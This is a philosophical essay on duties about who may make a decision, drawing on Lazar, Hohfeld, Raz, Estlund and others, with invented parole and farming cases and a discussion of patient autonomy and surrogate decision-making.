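# Duties about who makes a decision, and not only how it is made

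## What it means for a decision to belong to a particular agent

Some moral and legal duties specify which agent may or must make a decision. Anyone else who makes it breaches the duty, even if they decide correctly. For example, a judge may not try her own case, a neighbour may not choose a patient's treatment, and a contractor may not use a minister's powers. The more familiar duties about how to decide, such as weighing the evidence, being impartial and giving reasons, apply to whoever makes the decision. People often confuse the two kinds of duty, partly because an agent who should not be making a decision will often make it badly as well.

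Who makes a decision can change while the reasoning and the outcome stay the same, as in this invented case. A prisoner named Marsh applies for parole, and the legislature has given such decisions to a parole board of three members. The board reads his file, which holds two disciplinary reports from his first year, none from the six years since, a psychologist's assessment and an offer of work. It concludes that the risk is low enough, orders his release and publishes two pages of reasons. In a second version, a clerk whose job is to put the board's files in order reads the same file, reaches the same conclusion on the same grounds, writes the same two pages and stamps the release order himself. Marsh is released on the same morning in both versions.

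The clerk's result, reasoning and explanation all match the board's, so if something has gone wrong in the clerk's version, the fault cannot lie in any of them. Other decisions can be tested the same way. If someone still has a complaint when only the decider changes, and the output, reasons and explanation stay the same, the complaint is about who decided.

In this fixed-output test, "output" must mean the words on the order and what then happens to Marsh. It cannot include the order's legal effect, because a clerk's stamp does not legally release anyone, and the test is partly meant to bring out that difference. Likewise, the fixed explanation covers only why Marsh should have parole. A complete and honest account would also name the person who ruled, so it would differ between the two cases. A sceptic may grant the complaint but attribute it to risk, since this clerk got the case right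 but clerks who use the board's stamp without authority will get plenty of others wrong. To set risk aside, suppose also that the clerk would rule exactly as the board would over a thousand files. Somebody who thinks that competence alone entitles anyone to decide will now answer that no complaint is left. The test does not refute that answer, but it leaves the two sides disagreeing only about whether the identity of the decider matters in itself.

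### What, how and who

The most useful vocabulary for this comes from the philosopher Seth Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022). The paper is mainly about the explanations that governments and companies owe the public when they govern through opaque computer systems, but its argument rests on a general account of power. By power Lazar means one-way control, the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. He thinks such control is always presumptively objectionable because it exposes people to wrongful interference, ranks some above others, and takes the shaping of a shared life away from those who share it. A good enough end can override these objections, though in his view a moral residue remains. To remove the objections entirely, the powerful need good answers to three questions.

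Lazar separates three questions about people who hold power. The first is what they use the power for, and a good answer provides what he calls substantive justification. The second is how they use it, and the standard is what he calls procedural legitimacy: the powerful use no more power than their purpose requires, follow public rules and apply them consistently, let people see the evidence against them and reply to it, and others have real means to challenge and remove the powerful. The third is who uses the power, and the standard is proper authority, which means having the right to use it.

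If the clerk's ruling could be appealed in the same ways as the board's, the two rulings would be equal in what was decided and how, and would differ only in who decided. Lazar assumes that the right to exercise power that governs people comes from democratic authorisation, which the board has through the legislature and the clerk lacks. The clerk could not earn that right by deciding well and properly, because Lazar holds that good ends and good procedure may give someone a strong claim to authority, but the political community still has to license that person. In other cases, the question of who may decide is almost trivial. If B loves A, and A does not love B back, then A has power over B, and A's authority consists simply in the fact that whom she loves is her own affair.

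When power is justified in substance but exercised without authority, Lazar thinks the person subject to it will often have no valid complaint. The rest of the community clearly has one, he thinks, because its members collectively have a right to determine who exercises power and how. This fits the case where Marsh goes free, since he is unlikely to object. It fits less well if the board and the clerk would both have refused him. Marsh then stays in his cell on good grounds, but he applied to the board and the board has never ruled on his application, so the grievance seems to be his as well as the public's. Lazar leaves room for this, since he accepts that the decision may have infringed the person's due process rights. Probably both Marsh and the public can have a complaint against the clerk, and how much of it belongs to each varies with the case.

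Isaiah Berlin drew a related distinction much earlier in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin 1969), a lecture that the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library dates to 1958. He called the question "Who governs me?" logically distinct from the question of how far government interferes with me. Freedom from interference concerns the area of control, not its source, so a liberal-minded despot might leave his subjects a large measure of personal freedom, and a democracy might take a good deal of it away. Berlin thought the wish to govern oneself may run as deep as the wish for a free area of action, but that the two are wishes for different things. He separates who governs from how much they interfere, whereas the parole case separates who decides from how well they decide. The method is similar, though. If the ruler changes while the amount of interference stays the same, the subject can still ask who rules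 him. Lazar does the same with quality, holding that people living under a wise and benign dictator have good reason to overthrow him just because he is a dictator.

Even people who agree about aims need to work out who should decide. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) imagines a society in which nearly everyone takes individual rights seriously, but people disagree in good faith about what those rights require on abortion, hate speech or the treatment of criminal suspects. They need to settle these disagreements in order to act together, but their commitment to rights does not determine whether an elected legislature or a court should do so.

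### What kind of right a right to decide is

"The board has the right to decide" is ambiguous. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld complained that lawyers used "right" for several different legal relations and switched between them in the middle of an argument. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), he sorted these relations by pairing each with its opposite and with its correlative, the position of the person on the other side.

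A claim is a right in the strict sense. X's claim that Y stay off his land is the same relation as Y's duty to X to stay off. A liberty (Hohfeld preferred the word "privilege", and treated "liberty" as its closest synonym) is only the absence of a duty to refrain. X has a liberty to walk on his own land because he has no duty to keep off it. A power is the ability to change legal relations. A person has a power when the change depends on facts under human control and his control over them is paramount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* gives the example of a ship's captain who orders a midshipman to scrub the deck. Before the order the midshipman was free not to scrub it, and afterwards he has a duty to. A person has an immunity against an agent who lacks the power to change his position.

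| Relation | Plain meaning | In the parole case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Someone else owes the holder a duty | The board can insist that the clerk not rule |
| Liberty | The holder has no duty to refrain | The board does no wrong by ruling |
| Power | The holder can change someone's rights or duties by choosing to | The board's order makes Marsh's release lawful |
| Immunity | Someone else cannot make such a change | The clerk's stamp leaves Marsh's sentence as it was |

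From here on, a power to decide means a power in Hohfeld's sense, the ability to change someone's rights or duties by deciding. The clerk had no such power, though he had plenty of power in Lazar's sense, since the gate opened and Marsh went home.

A person can also have a power without the liberty to use it. Suppose the chair of the board has the power to sign certain orders alone, but has promised a victim's family to wait a week before signing one of them. If she signs it on the third day, the order may well take effect, even though she has broken her promise. Whether a decision counts is a separate question from whether the decider was wrong to make it.

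The philosophical literature on political authority has the same ambiguity on a larger scale. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the liberty to rule, the power to impose duties and the right to rule as different normative statuses. Reglitz (2015), in *Political legitimacy without a claim*, reports that philosophers disagree about whether a power or a claim lies at the core of political authority. Writers also define the terms differently. Enoch, in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, sets out a usage in which a state is legitimate when the process behind its commands makes it permissible to issue and enforce them, and has authority, a Hohfeldian power, when it can create duties by commanding. Lazar uses "authority" for the right to exercise power and "legitimacy" for obedience to the limits on its exercise, so neither word means the same in his work as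 in the usage Enoch sets out.

### A right to decide, a duty to stand aside and a duty to decide

With Hohfeld's terms in hand, the claim that a decision belongs to someone comes apart into three.

A decision may belong to an agent in the sense that the agent has the right to make it, which means having the power to make it and, ordinarily, the liberty to use that power. This right alone does not exclude others from making the decision. For example, two magistrates in the same town may each have the power to issue a search warrant, and neither wrongs the other by issuing it first.

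Saying that a decision belongs to one agent may mean that other agents have a duty not to make it. This duty does not follow from the agent's right to decide, as an example from Hohfeld shows. The owners of a shrimp salad tell X that he may eat it if he can, but that they do not agree not to interfere. X violates nobody's rights if he eats the salad, but he also has no grievance if an owner holds on to the dish and stops him, because he has a liberty to eat it without a claim against interference. Hohfeld criticized Lord Lindley for inferring, in *Quinn v. Leathem*, a general duty on everyone not to prevent a man from dealing with others from the man's liberty to do so. Hohfeld wrote that whether a liberty should come with such a duty is a question of justice and policy that people have to argue on its merits. Similarly, the fact that a board may rule on parole does not establish that the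 clerk may not. That conclusion needs its own support, such as a statute that gives the power to the board alone.

Conversely, others can have a duty not to make a decision even when the agent it belongs to is not free to make it. Hohfeld varies the example so that X owns the salad but has contracted with Y never to eat it. X has no liberty to eat it as far as Y is concerned, yet Y still has a duty not to eat it. Similarly, if the board has a duty not to rule on Marsh before next month, that duty does not permit the clerk to rule in the meantime. A decision does not pass to someone else just because the agent entitled to make it cannot act or may not yet act.

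Finally, the phrase may mean that the entitled decider has a duty to decide. Hohfeld shows that a person can have both a right to do something and a duty to do it. A landowner who contracts to go onto his own land has a duty to enter and is still at liberty to enter, because that liberty is the absence of a duty to stay off. A parole board is typically in a similar position. It may rule on parole, and it must rule when a prisoner who qualifies applies. Other agents have the power to decide but no duty to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the Constitution of the United States gives Congress the sole power to declare war, and nobody takes this to mean that Congress must declare one.

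An agent can breach the duty to decide even when no one else makes the decision. Suppose the board leaves Marsh's file unopened until his sentence ends, and no clerk decides in its place. The fixed-output test in its original form misses this breach because there is no second decider to swap in. The test can be changed slightly to compare a board that considers the application and refuses it with a board that never opens the file. Marsh stays in prison for the same length of time in both cases. If he has a complaint in the second case that he lacks in the first, it is that nobody decided his application.

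### Neighbouring duties

Duties to explain are the hardest to separate from duties about who decides, because Lazar ties the two together. He argues that authority depends on publicity, meaning that the people who authorise power must be able to tell that the right people hold it. In his example, a town deputises a hundred special litter constables, chosen at random by a computer system that notifies each of them in secret and keeps no record. When a constable orders a passer-by to pick up some litter, he cannot back up his claim to authority. Lazar concludes that the town tried to authorise the constables and failed. If he is right, even people the town picked can lack authority because they were picked in secret. But openness does not create authority where there was none. A signed, candid account of how the clerk came to rule on Marsh would have shown readers that the wrong man had ruled,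 without giving him the authority to do so.

Accuracy is easier to separate from the question of whose decision it is. A board that releases a man who goes on to reoffend has misjudged him, but the decision was still the board's to make. The clerk had no right to decide Marsh's case, even though he judged Marsh correctly. Fairness is also a separate question, since a scrupulous clerk could treat like cases alike and hear Marsh's side, while a lazy board does neither.

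A duty to answer for harm arises only if there is harm. The clerk who released Marsh may have to answer for it if Marsh then injures someone. If Marsh lives quietly for thirty years, there is no injury to answer for, but the clerk still had no right to release him. Finding a senior person to take the blame does not fix this. A minister may accept responsibility afterwards for what an official did without authority, but that does not make her the person who decided.

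### When one defect can be read both ways

Some complaints can be classed as being about either who made a decision or how it was made. Suppose the board, besides releasing Marsh, orders the prison to pay him compensation, which is a matter for the courts. Lazar would count this as a failure of procedural legitimacy, because he treats limits on the range of a power as part of "how". It is just as natural to say that the board was the wrong body to decide on compensation, as the clerk was the wrong person to decide on parole. The classification matters little here, since either way the board had no power to make the order.

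Suppose a judge owns shares in a company and tries a case against it. A critic might object to how she decides, because the shares will bias her reading of the evidence. She could answer this objection, at least in principle, by showing that her judgment follows from the evidence at every step. A critic might instead object that she is the wrong person to decide, because a shareholder should not try the company's case at all. Even a flawless judgment would not answer that objection. The fixed-output test shows which objection the critic has in mind. Suppose a judge who owns no shares gave the same judgment for the same reasons. If the critic would then be satisfied, the objection was to who made the decision.

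Both readings can be true, and one can support the other. Perhaps the legal system bars a judge from hearing a case about a company she owns shares in only because nobody else can measure how much the shares have biased her reasoning. The rule would then exist to protect sound and impartial reasoning, but it would still be a rule about who decides, and the judge would break it by hearing the case, before she had reasoned about anything. A judge who has no stake in a case but dislikes the defendant's accent is closer to someone who simply reasons badly. A higher court might reasonably send the case back to her with instructions to look at the evidence again, but it would make no sense to do the same with the shareholding judge.

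## Why knowing best does not settle who may decide

The fixed-output test won't persuade someone who thinks that the best judge of a question is entitled to decide it. Philosophers call rule by those who know best "epistocracy", and its most famous defence is Plato's. Outside politics, the idea that the best judge should decide can seem like common sense.

Suppose Ruth runs a farm in a river valley. Over the years she faces hundreds of yes-or-no questions, such as whether to spray the potatoes against blight this week, and answers 80 in every 100 correctly. An adviser answers 95 in every 100 correctly. The adviser could be an agronomist or a computer program, and most of the arguments below apply equally to both. Ruth would be foolish to ignore the adviser. The harder question is whether the adviser's record gives it authority over her, so that she has a duty to spray once it answers "spray".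 "Authority" here means a power, in Hohfeld's sense, to give someone a duty by directing her.

Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, sets out the political version of the inference in four steps: political questions have true answers; only a small elite knows them; if so, those who know them should rule; therefore the elite should rule. Many democrats deny the first step and say the answers are a matter of personal preference, while others deny the second and say knowledge of them is spread evenly. Neither reply helps Ruth, since blight either strikes or does not, and the adviser predicts it better than she does. Even in politics, as Viehoff (2016) points out in *Authority and Expertise*, people who think that no policy is better than another, or that nobody judges policy better than anyone else, will struggle to explain why they criticise politicians or prefer one candidate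 to another. That leaves the third step to dispute, which says that those who know the answers should rule.

### The expert/boss fallacy

David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy, argues that knowing best does not give someone the right to decide. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan on Cato Unbound, an online debate journal, he imagines Caplan reasoning that economists know best and so should get more votes. Estlund replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls this reasoning the expert/boss fallacy.

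A claim about who knows best does not logically imply a claim about who may rule without a further premise connecting the two. The obvious candidate is that whoever knows best may make and enforce laws. Estlund tests this premise on religion. If it were true, then to find out whether Catholics had a right to rule, everyone else would only need to decide whether Catholic doctrine was correct. If the Catholics were powerful enough, only they would need to decide. The same objection applies to rule by economists.

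Estlund's own connecting premise is more demanding. Expertise can justify authority only if the claim to expertise is acceptable to all qualified points of view. These include a wide range of outlooks that are neither crazy nor vicious, though many will be mistaken. He conjectures that no ranking of citizens into political knowers and non-knowers would pass this test. For example, a reasonable citizen could worry that higher education goes along with some other trait that narrows people's moral vision. Estlund does not say whether this worry is correct, because his argument requires only that a reasonable person could have it.

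In Ruth's case, this premise rules out less than it seems to. No reasonable person would dispute the adviser's record of 95 against her 80 on blight, so the adviser's claim to know better passes the test of general acceptability. Passing does not make the adviser her boss, because Estlund treats general acceptability as a requirement for authority, not a guarantee of it. But then something else has to explain why she need not obey. The premise applies more clearly to a question like whether to flood the lower farms to save the town downstream, because many reasonable people would reject anyone's claim to be right about 95 per cent of such questions.

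Lippert-Rasmussen likewise objects that Estlund's argument overlooks some plausible epistocratic views and does not block every form of rule by the knowledgeable. He offers a more modest reason for resisting the third step, which is that a community's options may depend on who is choosing. Suppose the valley's farmers would build a flood bank if they had decided on it together, but would stay at home if the adviser ordered it. The valley might then do better with the farmers' second-best plan than with the adviser's best, because the farmers have better plans to choose from. This reason applies only where the two sets of options differ.

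Estlund returned to gaps in competence in a draft paper, *Epistocratic Paternalism* (2019). Adults may interfere in a young child's choices to prevent serious mistakes, but he thinks the gap in competence is probably not the whole explanation. There is plausibly also a threshold of competence above which a person is protected from interference, even by someone more competent. Ruth is presumably above it if she is right 80 percent of the time, but she might not be at 55 percent, which is little better than a coin toss. Estlund does not say where the threshold lies, and he presents the comparison between paternalism and political rule as a difficulty for his own side. Suppose people have a right against what he calls asymmetrical subjection, being subject to legal power that they do not hold over others in return. If a large enough gap in competence can override the right against paternalism,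 democrats need to explain why it could not override this right too. Political decisions are also harder to protect than private ones because they affect other people, just as blight in Ruth's fields can spread to her neighbours'.

### Raz's account of authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz built the most influential modern theory of authority, which he called the service conception, on the idea that authority helps people do what they already have reason to do. In *The Problem of Authority*, he describes the underlying problem as how anyone could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. Kirby's *The Service Conception* (2017) separates the theory into its parts.

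On Raz's account, a duty combines a reason to act as directed with a second, "exclusionary" reason not to act on certain opposing considerations. If the adviser has authority over Ruth, an instruction to spray replaces her own view of the weather as the basis for what she does, rather than being weighed against it. Raz calls reasons that work this way pre-emptive.

The adviser has this authority only under certain conditions. The normal justification thesis requires that Ruth would conform better to the reasons she already has by trying to follow the adviser's directives than by not trying. At 95 against 80, this condition seems to hold. The dependence thesis requires the directives to come from an attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to Ruth. An agronomist who tells her to spray because he earns a commission on fungicide fails this condition, even in weeks when spraying is right.

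Ruth might set her own judgment aside because the adviser is usually right when they disagree. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 23 questions in every 100, and the adviser will be right on 19 of these and Ruth on 4. If she follows her own view every time they disagree, she will get 80 right, the same as without the adviser. Overriding the adviser helps her only on questions where, even knowing that the adviser disagrees, she is more likely than not to be right. But the same figures give some support to a critic of pre-emption. Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that deliberation never needs exclusionary reasons. Ruth could reach 95 just by treating the adviser's answers as very strong evidence, without supposing that they excluded anything.

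Raz's independence condition also requires that the matter be one on which conforming to reason is better than deciding for oneself without authority. According to Kirby, its main purpose is to recognise autonomy. People partly create what is valuable in their own lives by choosing projects, commitments and relationships, so they sometimes have reason to decide for themselves even when they would choose better by following someone else. Suppose Ruth is wondering whether to marry a man who would never live on a farm, and the adviser is right 95 times in 100 about marriages too. The normal justification thesis might well hold, but the adviser would still have no authority if it matters more that Ruth chooses her husband herself than that she chooses correctly.

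So even a theory built on getting things right leaves room for duties about who decides. Even a perfectly accurate adviser would lack the power to settle a decision of this kind for her. But the condition shows only that Ruth has no duty to obey. As with Hohfeld's shrimp salad, it takes a further argument to show that others have a duty to leave the choice to her. An obvious starting point is the value of her choosing for herself. The condition also weighs deciding for oneself against conforming to reason, and conforming to reason may matter more where a mistake would be terrible enough, so a duty that rests on this ground will usually be pro tanto. And because the condition compares Ruth's own judgment with an authority's, it does not explain why one outsider should decide rather than another, such as the parole board rather than the clerk in Marsh's case.

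### Advice and orders

Stephen Darwall, a moral philosopher, thinks Raz's theory goes wrong at an earlier step than the independence condition. His example is a financial expert who knows how you should save for retirement. Darwall holds that she is not entitled to give you orders, even if you would do best by treating her as if she were. Similarly, if Ruth ignores the adviser and loses the crop, she has been foolish but has not disobeyed anyone.

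Darwall holds that authority requires the standing to hold people to account, and that being right about what is good for them does not confer that standing. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), he argues that the normal justification thesis offers "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. If someone pays you to believe that it will rain, for example, you have a reason to hold the belief but no evidence of rain. Similarly, the benefit Ruth would get from treating the adviser as an authority is a reason to do so, but it does not show that the adviser is one. An agronomist could acquire the standing to hold her to account, perhaps through a contract or a public appointment, but it is less clear that a program could.

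Raz replied that the normal justification thesis does not hold when the only reason to think an instruction correct is that it represents an expert's view. He said expertise matters when it is combined with other considerations, such as a need for coordination or for a precise line where reason gives only a vague one. This is a large concession, because on the question of blight in a single field, the 15-point difference now gives the adviser no authority. That result is hard to derive from the thesis as Raz originally stated it, since Ruth would conform better to her reasons by following the adviser.

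The river is different because all the farms in the valley draw on it, and if each opens its sluice at will, the river runs dry in August. The farmers need a rota, and someone who understands the river will write a better one. This case involves both knowledge and a need that no farmer can meet alone.

Kenneth Himma attacked the normal justification thesis more directly in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me* (2007). He argued that it fails both as a reason for an individual to accept someone's authority and as a test of whether a state is morally legitimate. Tucker's *The Limits of Razian Authority* (2012) answers one part of this attack, the complaint that Raz sets no substantive limits on what an authority may govern. Tucker thinks Raz does set such limits, though "reluctantly and equivocally". Tucker finds more force in Scott Hershovitz's objection that the thesis gives no ground for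 denying legitimacy to a rational and expert dictator. Suppose a stranger seizes the sluices and runs an excellent rota. The farmers conform better to their reasons under him, and the thesis gives them no basis for objecting that nobody put him in charge.

Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, thinks Darwall goes too far in the other direction. She agrees that expertise is not sufficient for authority, and she also denies that it is necessary, but she argues that it can be a ground of authority. One part of her defence answers Darwall's claim that people are not accountable to experts. She reasons that people can be blamed for believing something against plain evidence, so they can be accountable to the truth, including truths about how they should act.

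The other part uses a distinction from David Enoch to explain how an order differs from advice. If you remind me that today is my grandmother's birthday, you point out a reason to call her that I already had. A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing activates the approaching driver's dormant reason to stop. Peter thinks advice works like the reminder and an authoritative directive works like the step. Telling Ruth to spray only informs her about her reasons, whereas issuing the rota activates her standing reason to coordinate with her neighbours, which gives her a reason to keep her sluice shut on Tuesdays.

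Peter's main example is a rule about which side of the road to drive on, which does little to show why expertise matters. Either side would do, so an ignorant official could make the rule as well as an expert, and the official's authority seems to come entirely from the need to coordinate. The river example suits her argument better, since a bad rota would leave some farms dry, and so does her example of a flight attendant in an emergency. If he panics and shouts random instructions that happen to get everyone out, she says, he has been effective but did not have legitimate authority, because he did not know what he was doing.

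She also thinks political questions soon go beyond what expertise can settle. On abortion, climate change or social services, people can validly contest what the experts claim, and the authority of a decision then has to come from citizens' accountability to one another. Two people in a dispute can appoint an arbitrator and hold themselves to the result without believing it shows which of them was right. But she holds that when real expertise is available, a government can lose legitimacy by disregarding it.

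### Finding the expert

So far we have assumed that Ruth knows the adviser is right 95 times in 100. Raz said in 2006 that an authority's subjects must be able to know whether it is legitimate. Kirby argues that Raz cannot easily keep this requirement. Raz needs it to maintain that people who obey still rely on their own judgment, since they judge who has authority. But he has to drop it to claim that a government acting on true beliefs about the good life has authority over citizens who reject those beliefs.

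Viehoff uses the same concern to argue against expert rule without relying on Estlund's acceptability premise or on any claim about equality. He says an expert's authority is compensatory, meaning that its point is to make up for the subject's own unreliability. It cannot do that if she is just as unreliable at identifying the expert and understanding what the expert directs her to do.

Suppose several people offer Ruth advice, and she picks the true expert with probability *q* and otherwise picks a pretender who is right half the time. If she obeys whoever she picks, she will be right with probability 0.95*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*), which beats her own 0.80 only if *q* is greater than two thirds. If the pretenders were always wrong, *q* would have to be above 84 per cent. Viehoff says that the subject must be more reliable at identifying the expert than at judging the matter itself. That fits the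 case where pretenders are always wrong, but it is too strict where they are right half the time, since Ruth would then gain from obeying even if she identified the expert only 70 per cent of the time. His general point still holds, because Ruth does not benefit from an expert she cannot identify.

Ruth can easily find the expert on blight by counting infected fields at the end of the season. She doesn't need the expertise herself, just as, in Viehoff's example, people can tell whether a shoe fits without being able to make one. Moral questions are different because people assess someone else's answers with the same judgment they use to reach their own. Saying that an adviser is right 95 times in 100 assumes that someone has marked the answers. If the question is whether to flood the lower farms to save the town, Ruth and her neighbour will each mark by their own considered view, so they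 may each reliably find someone wiser than themselves but choose different people. A political authority must have authority over most of the community, which Viehoff calls the convergence condition. He thinks expertise is very unlikely to satisfy it in a society where people's moral outlooks differ widely. Traits that everyone can recognise, such as a general lack of bias, are too common to single out one ruler.

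People can also obey an expert without knowing that expertise justifies their obedience, as a child obeys a parent. The farmers might follow any program that carries a certain manufacturer's badge, and do well for years because programs with that badge happen to be accurate. Viehoff doubts that such an arrangement would stay beneficial in politics. A position of authority brings rewards, so people have an incentive to acquire the badge without being accurate, and followers who never knew why the badge mattered will not notice when it no longer indicates accuracy.

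His conclusion depends on facts about moral disagreement, as he acknowledges, and he allows expert authority in narrower cases. If a passenger on a plane has a heart attack, and a doctor who cannot do the resuscitation himself tells you how to do it, you ought to follow his orders because you already have a duty to help save a life. The doctor need not be an expert on whether you have that duty. This limits what we can conclude from Darwall's retirement example, where only your own interests are at stake. If Ruth owes it to her neighbours to keep blight out of the valley, a reliable instruction to spray may bind her, even though advice about her pension could not.

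Viehoff also distinguishes a duty to obey experts from a reason to appoint them. An office can have authority on other grounds, such as the need for coordination, and a candidate's reliability is then one good reason among others to choose her. But the best candidate has no right to the job. She may deserve recognition, but a prize would provide that. If a less able candidate gets the office, she also gets its authority. So if a clerk judges parole cases better than the board does, that is at most a reason to appoint her to the board.

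### Arneson's instrumentalism

Richard Arneson accepts none of these limits as basic. In *Democracy is not intrinsically just*, Arneson (2004) takes his principle from a Bertolt Brecht play in which a character says that things belong to the people who are good for them. He argues that a person has a moral right to exercise political power just to the extent that granting it produces the best consequences overall. On this view nobody has a right to a share of power by birth, which rules out a citizen's claim to an equal say as firmly as a noble's claim to hereditary power.

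Arneson's best case for obeying the competent is in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019). In his example, a boat full of refugees sinks off a crowded beach. Everyone on the beach who can help at reasonable cost has a duty to do so, but only a few people have lifeguard training, and only they can organise a rescue that saves everybody. Praying to the gods of the ocean does not fulfil the duty, and neither does swimming out alone through sharks when a safe boat is available. The others therefore have to do what the lifeguards tell them. Arneson argues that, similarly, if only a nondemocratic government could protect people from the dangers of anarchy, citizens would have a duty to cooperate with it, though he calls this a "big if".

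Even Arneson does not think that knowing best settles who may decide. He says his view is not that the competent have a right to rule. Experts might make better laws while people's lives went worse, perhaps because voting encourages public spirit and a willingness to cooperate. Competence matters only to the extent that giving power to the competent improves results. He also doubts that anyone can write a neutral test for the most important kind of competence, knowing what justice requires, and he himself supports democracy for its results. In the valley, the adviser's 15 extra correct answers are therefore only one of many things to weigh. If the farmers quarrel less and repair the flood banks more willingly when they run the river themselves, then perhaps they should run it, even though the program would write better rotas.

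The beach example is persuasive, but it does not favour Arneson over his critics. Viehoff's argument would also allow authority there, because the sunbathers already have a duty to rescue, agree on what success would be, and can presumably tell who the lifeguards are. The two sides disagree when the valley does very slightly better with the program in charge, even after counting every consequence, including those for public spirit. Arneson's principle then gives the farmers no right to a say, but if there is a right against asymmetrical subjection, they still have a complaint, however good the rotas are.

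## Decisions reserved to the person affected, and decisions closed to an interested party

The farmers can claim a say over the river because they all depend on it. The success or failure of Ruth's marriage, however, mostly affects her. Under Raz's independence condition, she has no duty to obey an adviser about it, but the condition does not by itself give other people a duty to leave the choice to her.

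The argument from autonomy is that people shape their own lives partly by choosing, and nobody else can do the choosing for them. Suppose Ruth's father picks her husband and happens to pick the man she would have chosen herself. She ends up with the same marriage, but she has lost the chance to shape her life by making that choice. The main threat to that chance is other people taking over the decision, so protecting it means giving them a duty to leave the decision to her.

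Ruth usually knows her own tastes and circumstances better than other people do, which is a more modest argument for leaving the choice to her. That argument rests on accuracy, so it fails if an adviser knows better. The argument from autonomy still applies in that case. It has more force for marriage than for the choice of fungicide, because choosing a fungicide does little to shape a life.

### A right to choose wrongly

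Suppose Ruth's father is dying and asks to see her, but she stays at home because of an old quarrel. Suppose also that she ought to go. Her brother may plead with her, but it doesn't follow that he may force her into the car.

Jeremy Waldron defended this combination of views in *A Right to Do Wrong* (1981). A course outline from Pomona College distinguishes two claims in the paper. The weaker is that a person can have a right that others not interfere with her actions, even when those actions are wrong. The stronger is that, given the nature of rights, there must be rights of this kind.

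Separating liberties from claims, as Pomona College's *Rights to Do Wrong* does, removes the apparent contradiction in the weaker view. If Ruth has a duty to visit her father, she has no liberty to stay at home. She can still have a claim that her brother not force her to go, because that claim consists of his duty not to force her.

The stronger claim, that people can have a right to do wrong, rests on the idea that rights protect the choices by which people make their lives. Morality bears on most of those choices, so a right that lapsed whenever its holder chose wrongly would protect little more than choices between trivial options. *Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong* (2017) disputes this, arguing that permissible options can differ morally, as a generous gift differs from an adequate one, and that morally indifferent options can differ in other ways that matter, as two careers do. A person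 could therefore develop her character and shape her life without any right to do wrong. The paper attributes the intuition that such rights exist to a principle of caution.

If caution is the whole explanation, Ruth's brother must hold back only because people in his position are so often mistaken, and a brother who was never mistaken would be allowed to drive her to the hospital. That is hard to accept, though perhaps only because we have no experience of people who are never mistaken.

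### A refusal that doctors had to accept

The English High Court dealt with a much graver choice in *Re B* (2002). Ms B was paralysed from the neck down and could not breathe without a ventilator. She asked her doctors to turn it off, and they refused. They hoped rehabilitation would help her come to value her life, and some felt she was asking them to kill her.

The judge, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, had to decide whether Ms B had capacity, not whether the doctors were right about rehabilitation. Having capacity means, roughly, being able to understand the relevant information and weigh it to reach a choice. The judge found that Ms B had capacity, ruled that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully, and awarded her £100 in damages. Capacity works here like Estlund's threshold of competence. Because Ms B met it, even a doctor with better judgment had no right to decide for her.

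Suppose a computer program had read everything Ms B ever wrote and predicted her refusal with certainty. If the doctors had relied on the prediction and switched off the ventilator without asking her, they would have done what she wanted but still wronged her, because a patient who can choose is entitled to make the decision herself, even when others can predict it.

### When the patient cannot decide

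Many patients who face such decisions are unconscious, or have dementia too severe for them to weigh the options. The usual approach is to look first for an advance directive, a document in which the patient said what treatment she would want. If there is none, or it does not cover the situation, someone else tries to choose as the patient would have, which lawyers and doctors call substituted judgment. If nobody can tell what she would have chosen, the decision-maker goes by her best interests. The details vary between legal systems.

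These standards leave the patient different amounts of authority. With an advance directive, the patient made the decision herself, in advance. Substituted judgment, as *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains, combines a factual question about what she would have decided with a moral claim that others should act on the answer. Because she has made no decision, others can respect her autonomy only by guessing accurately. Under a best-interests standard, her wishes are evidence of what is good for her, but they need not determine the decision.

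Someone still has to make the guess. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports that most American states give the task to a surrogate, who decides on the patient's behalf. If the patient has not named one, the state supplies a ranked list of relatives.

Relatives are often wrong about what the patient would want. Shalowitz and colleagues draw on a review of 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would accept in hypothetical illnesses, and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs and 151 scenarios, the surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those the law would have appointed, and pairs who had discussed the patient's wishes did no better than pairs who had not. Several studies found doctors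 even less accurate than surrogates. The finding about discussion is less certain than the others, because *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with a 29 per cent increase in accuracy.

Even 68 per cent can overstate how well relatives predict patients' choices, because on some questions nearly every patient gives the same answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a study of 200 pairs of patients and surrogates who considered imaginary strokes. In that study, 195 of the patients wanted a clot-dissolving drug, and the surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly in 96 per cent of cases. A stranger who guessed "yes" every time would have been right in 97.5 per cent. The researchers also calculated kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.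 It ranged from 0.18 for the drug to −0.02 for a question about joining a particular kind of clinical trial.

Some of these errors may occur because surrogates are not doing the job the law gives them. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study, mostly of white, educated American women, in which 78 per cent of surrogates concentrated more on the patient's well-being than on their preferences. A daughter who asks what would be best for her father might be bad at predicting what he would choose and still decide thoughtfully.

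### Letting a program predict

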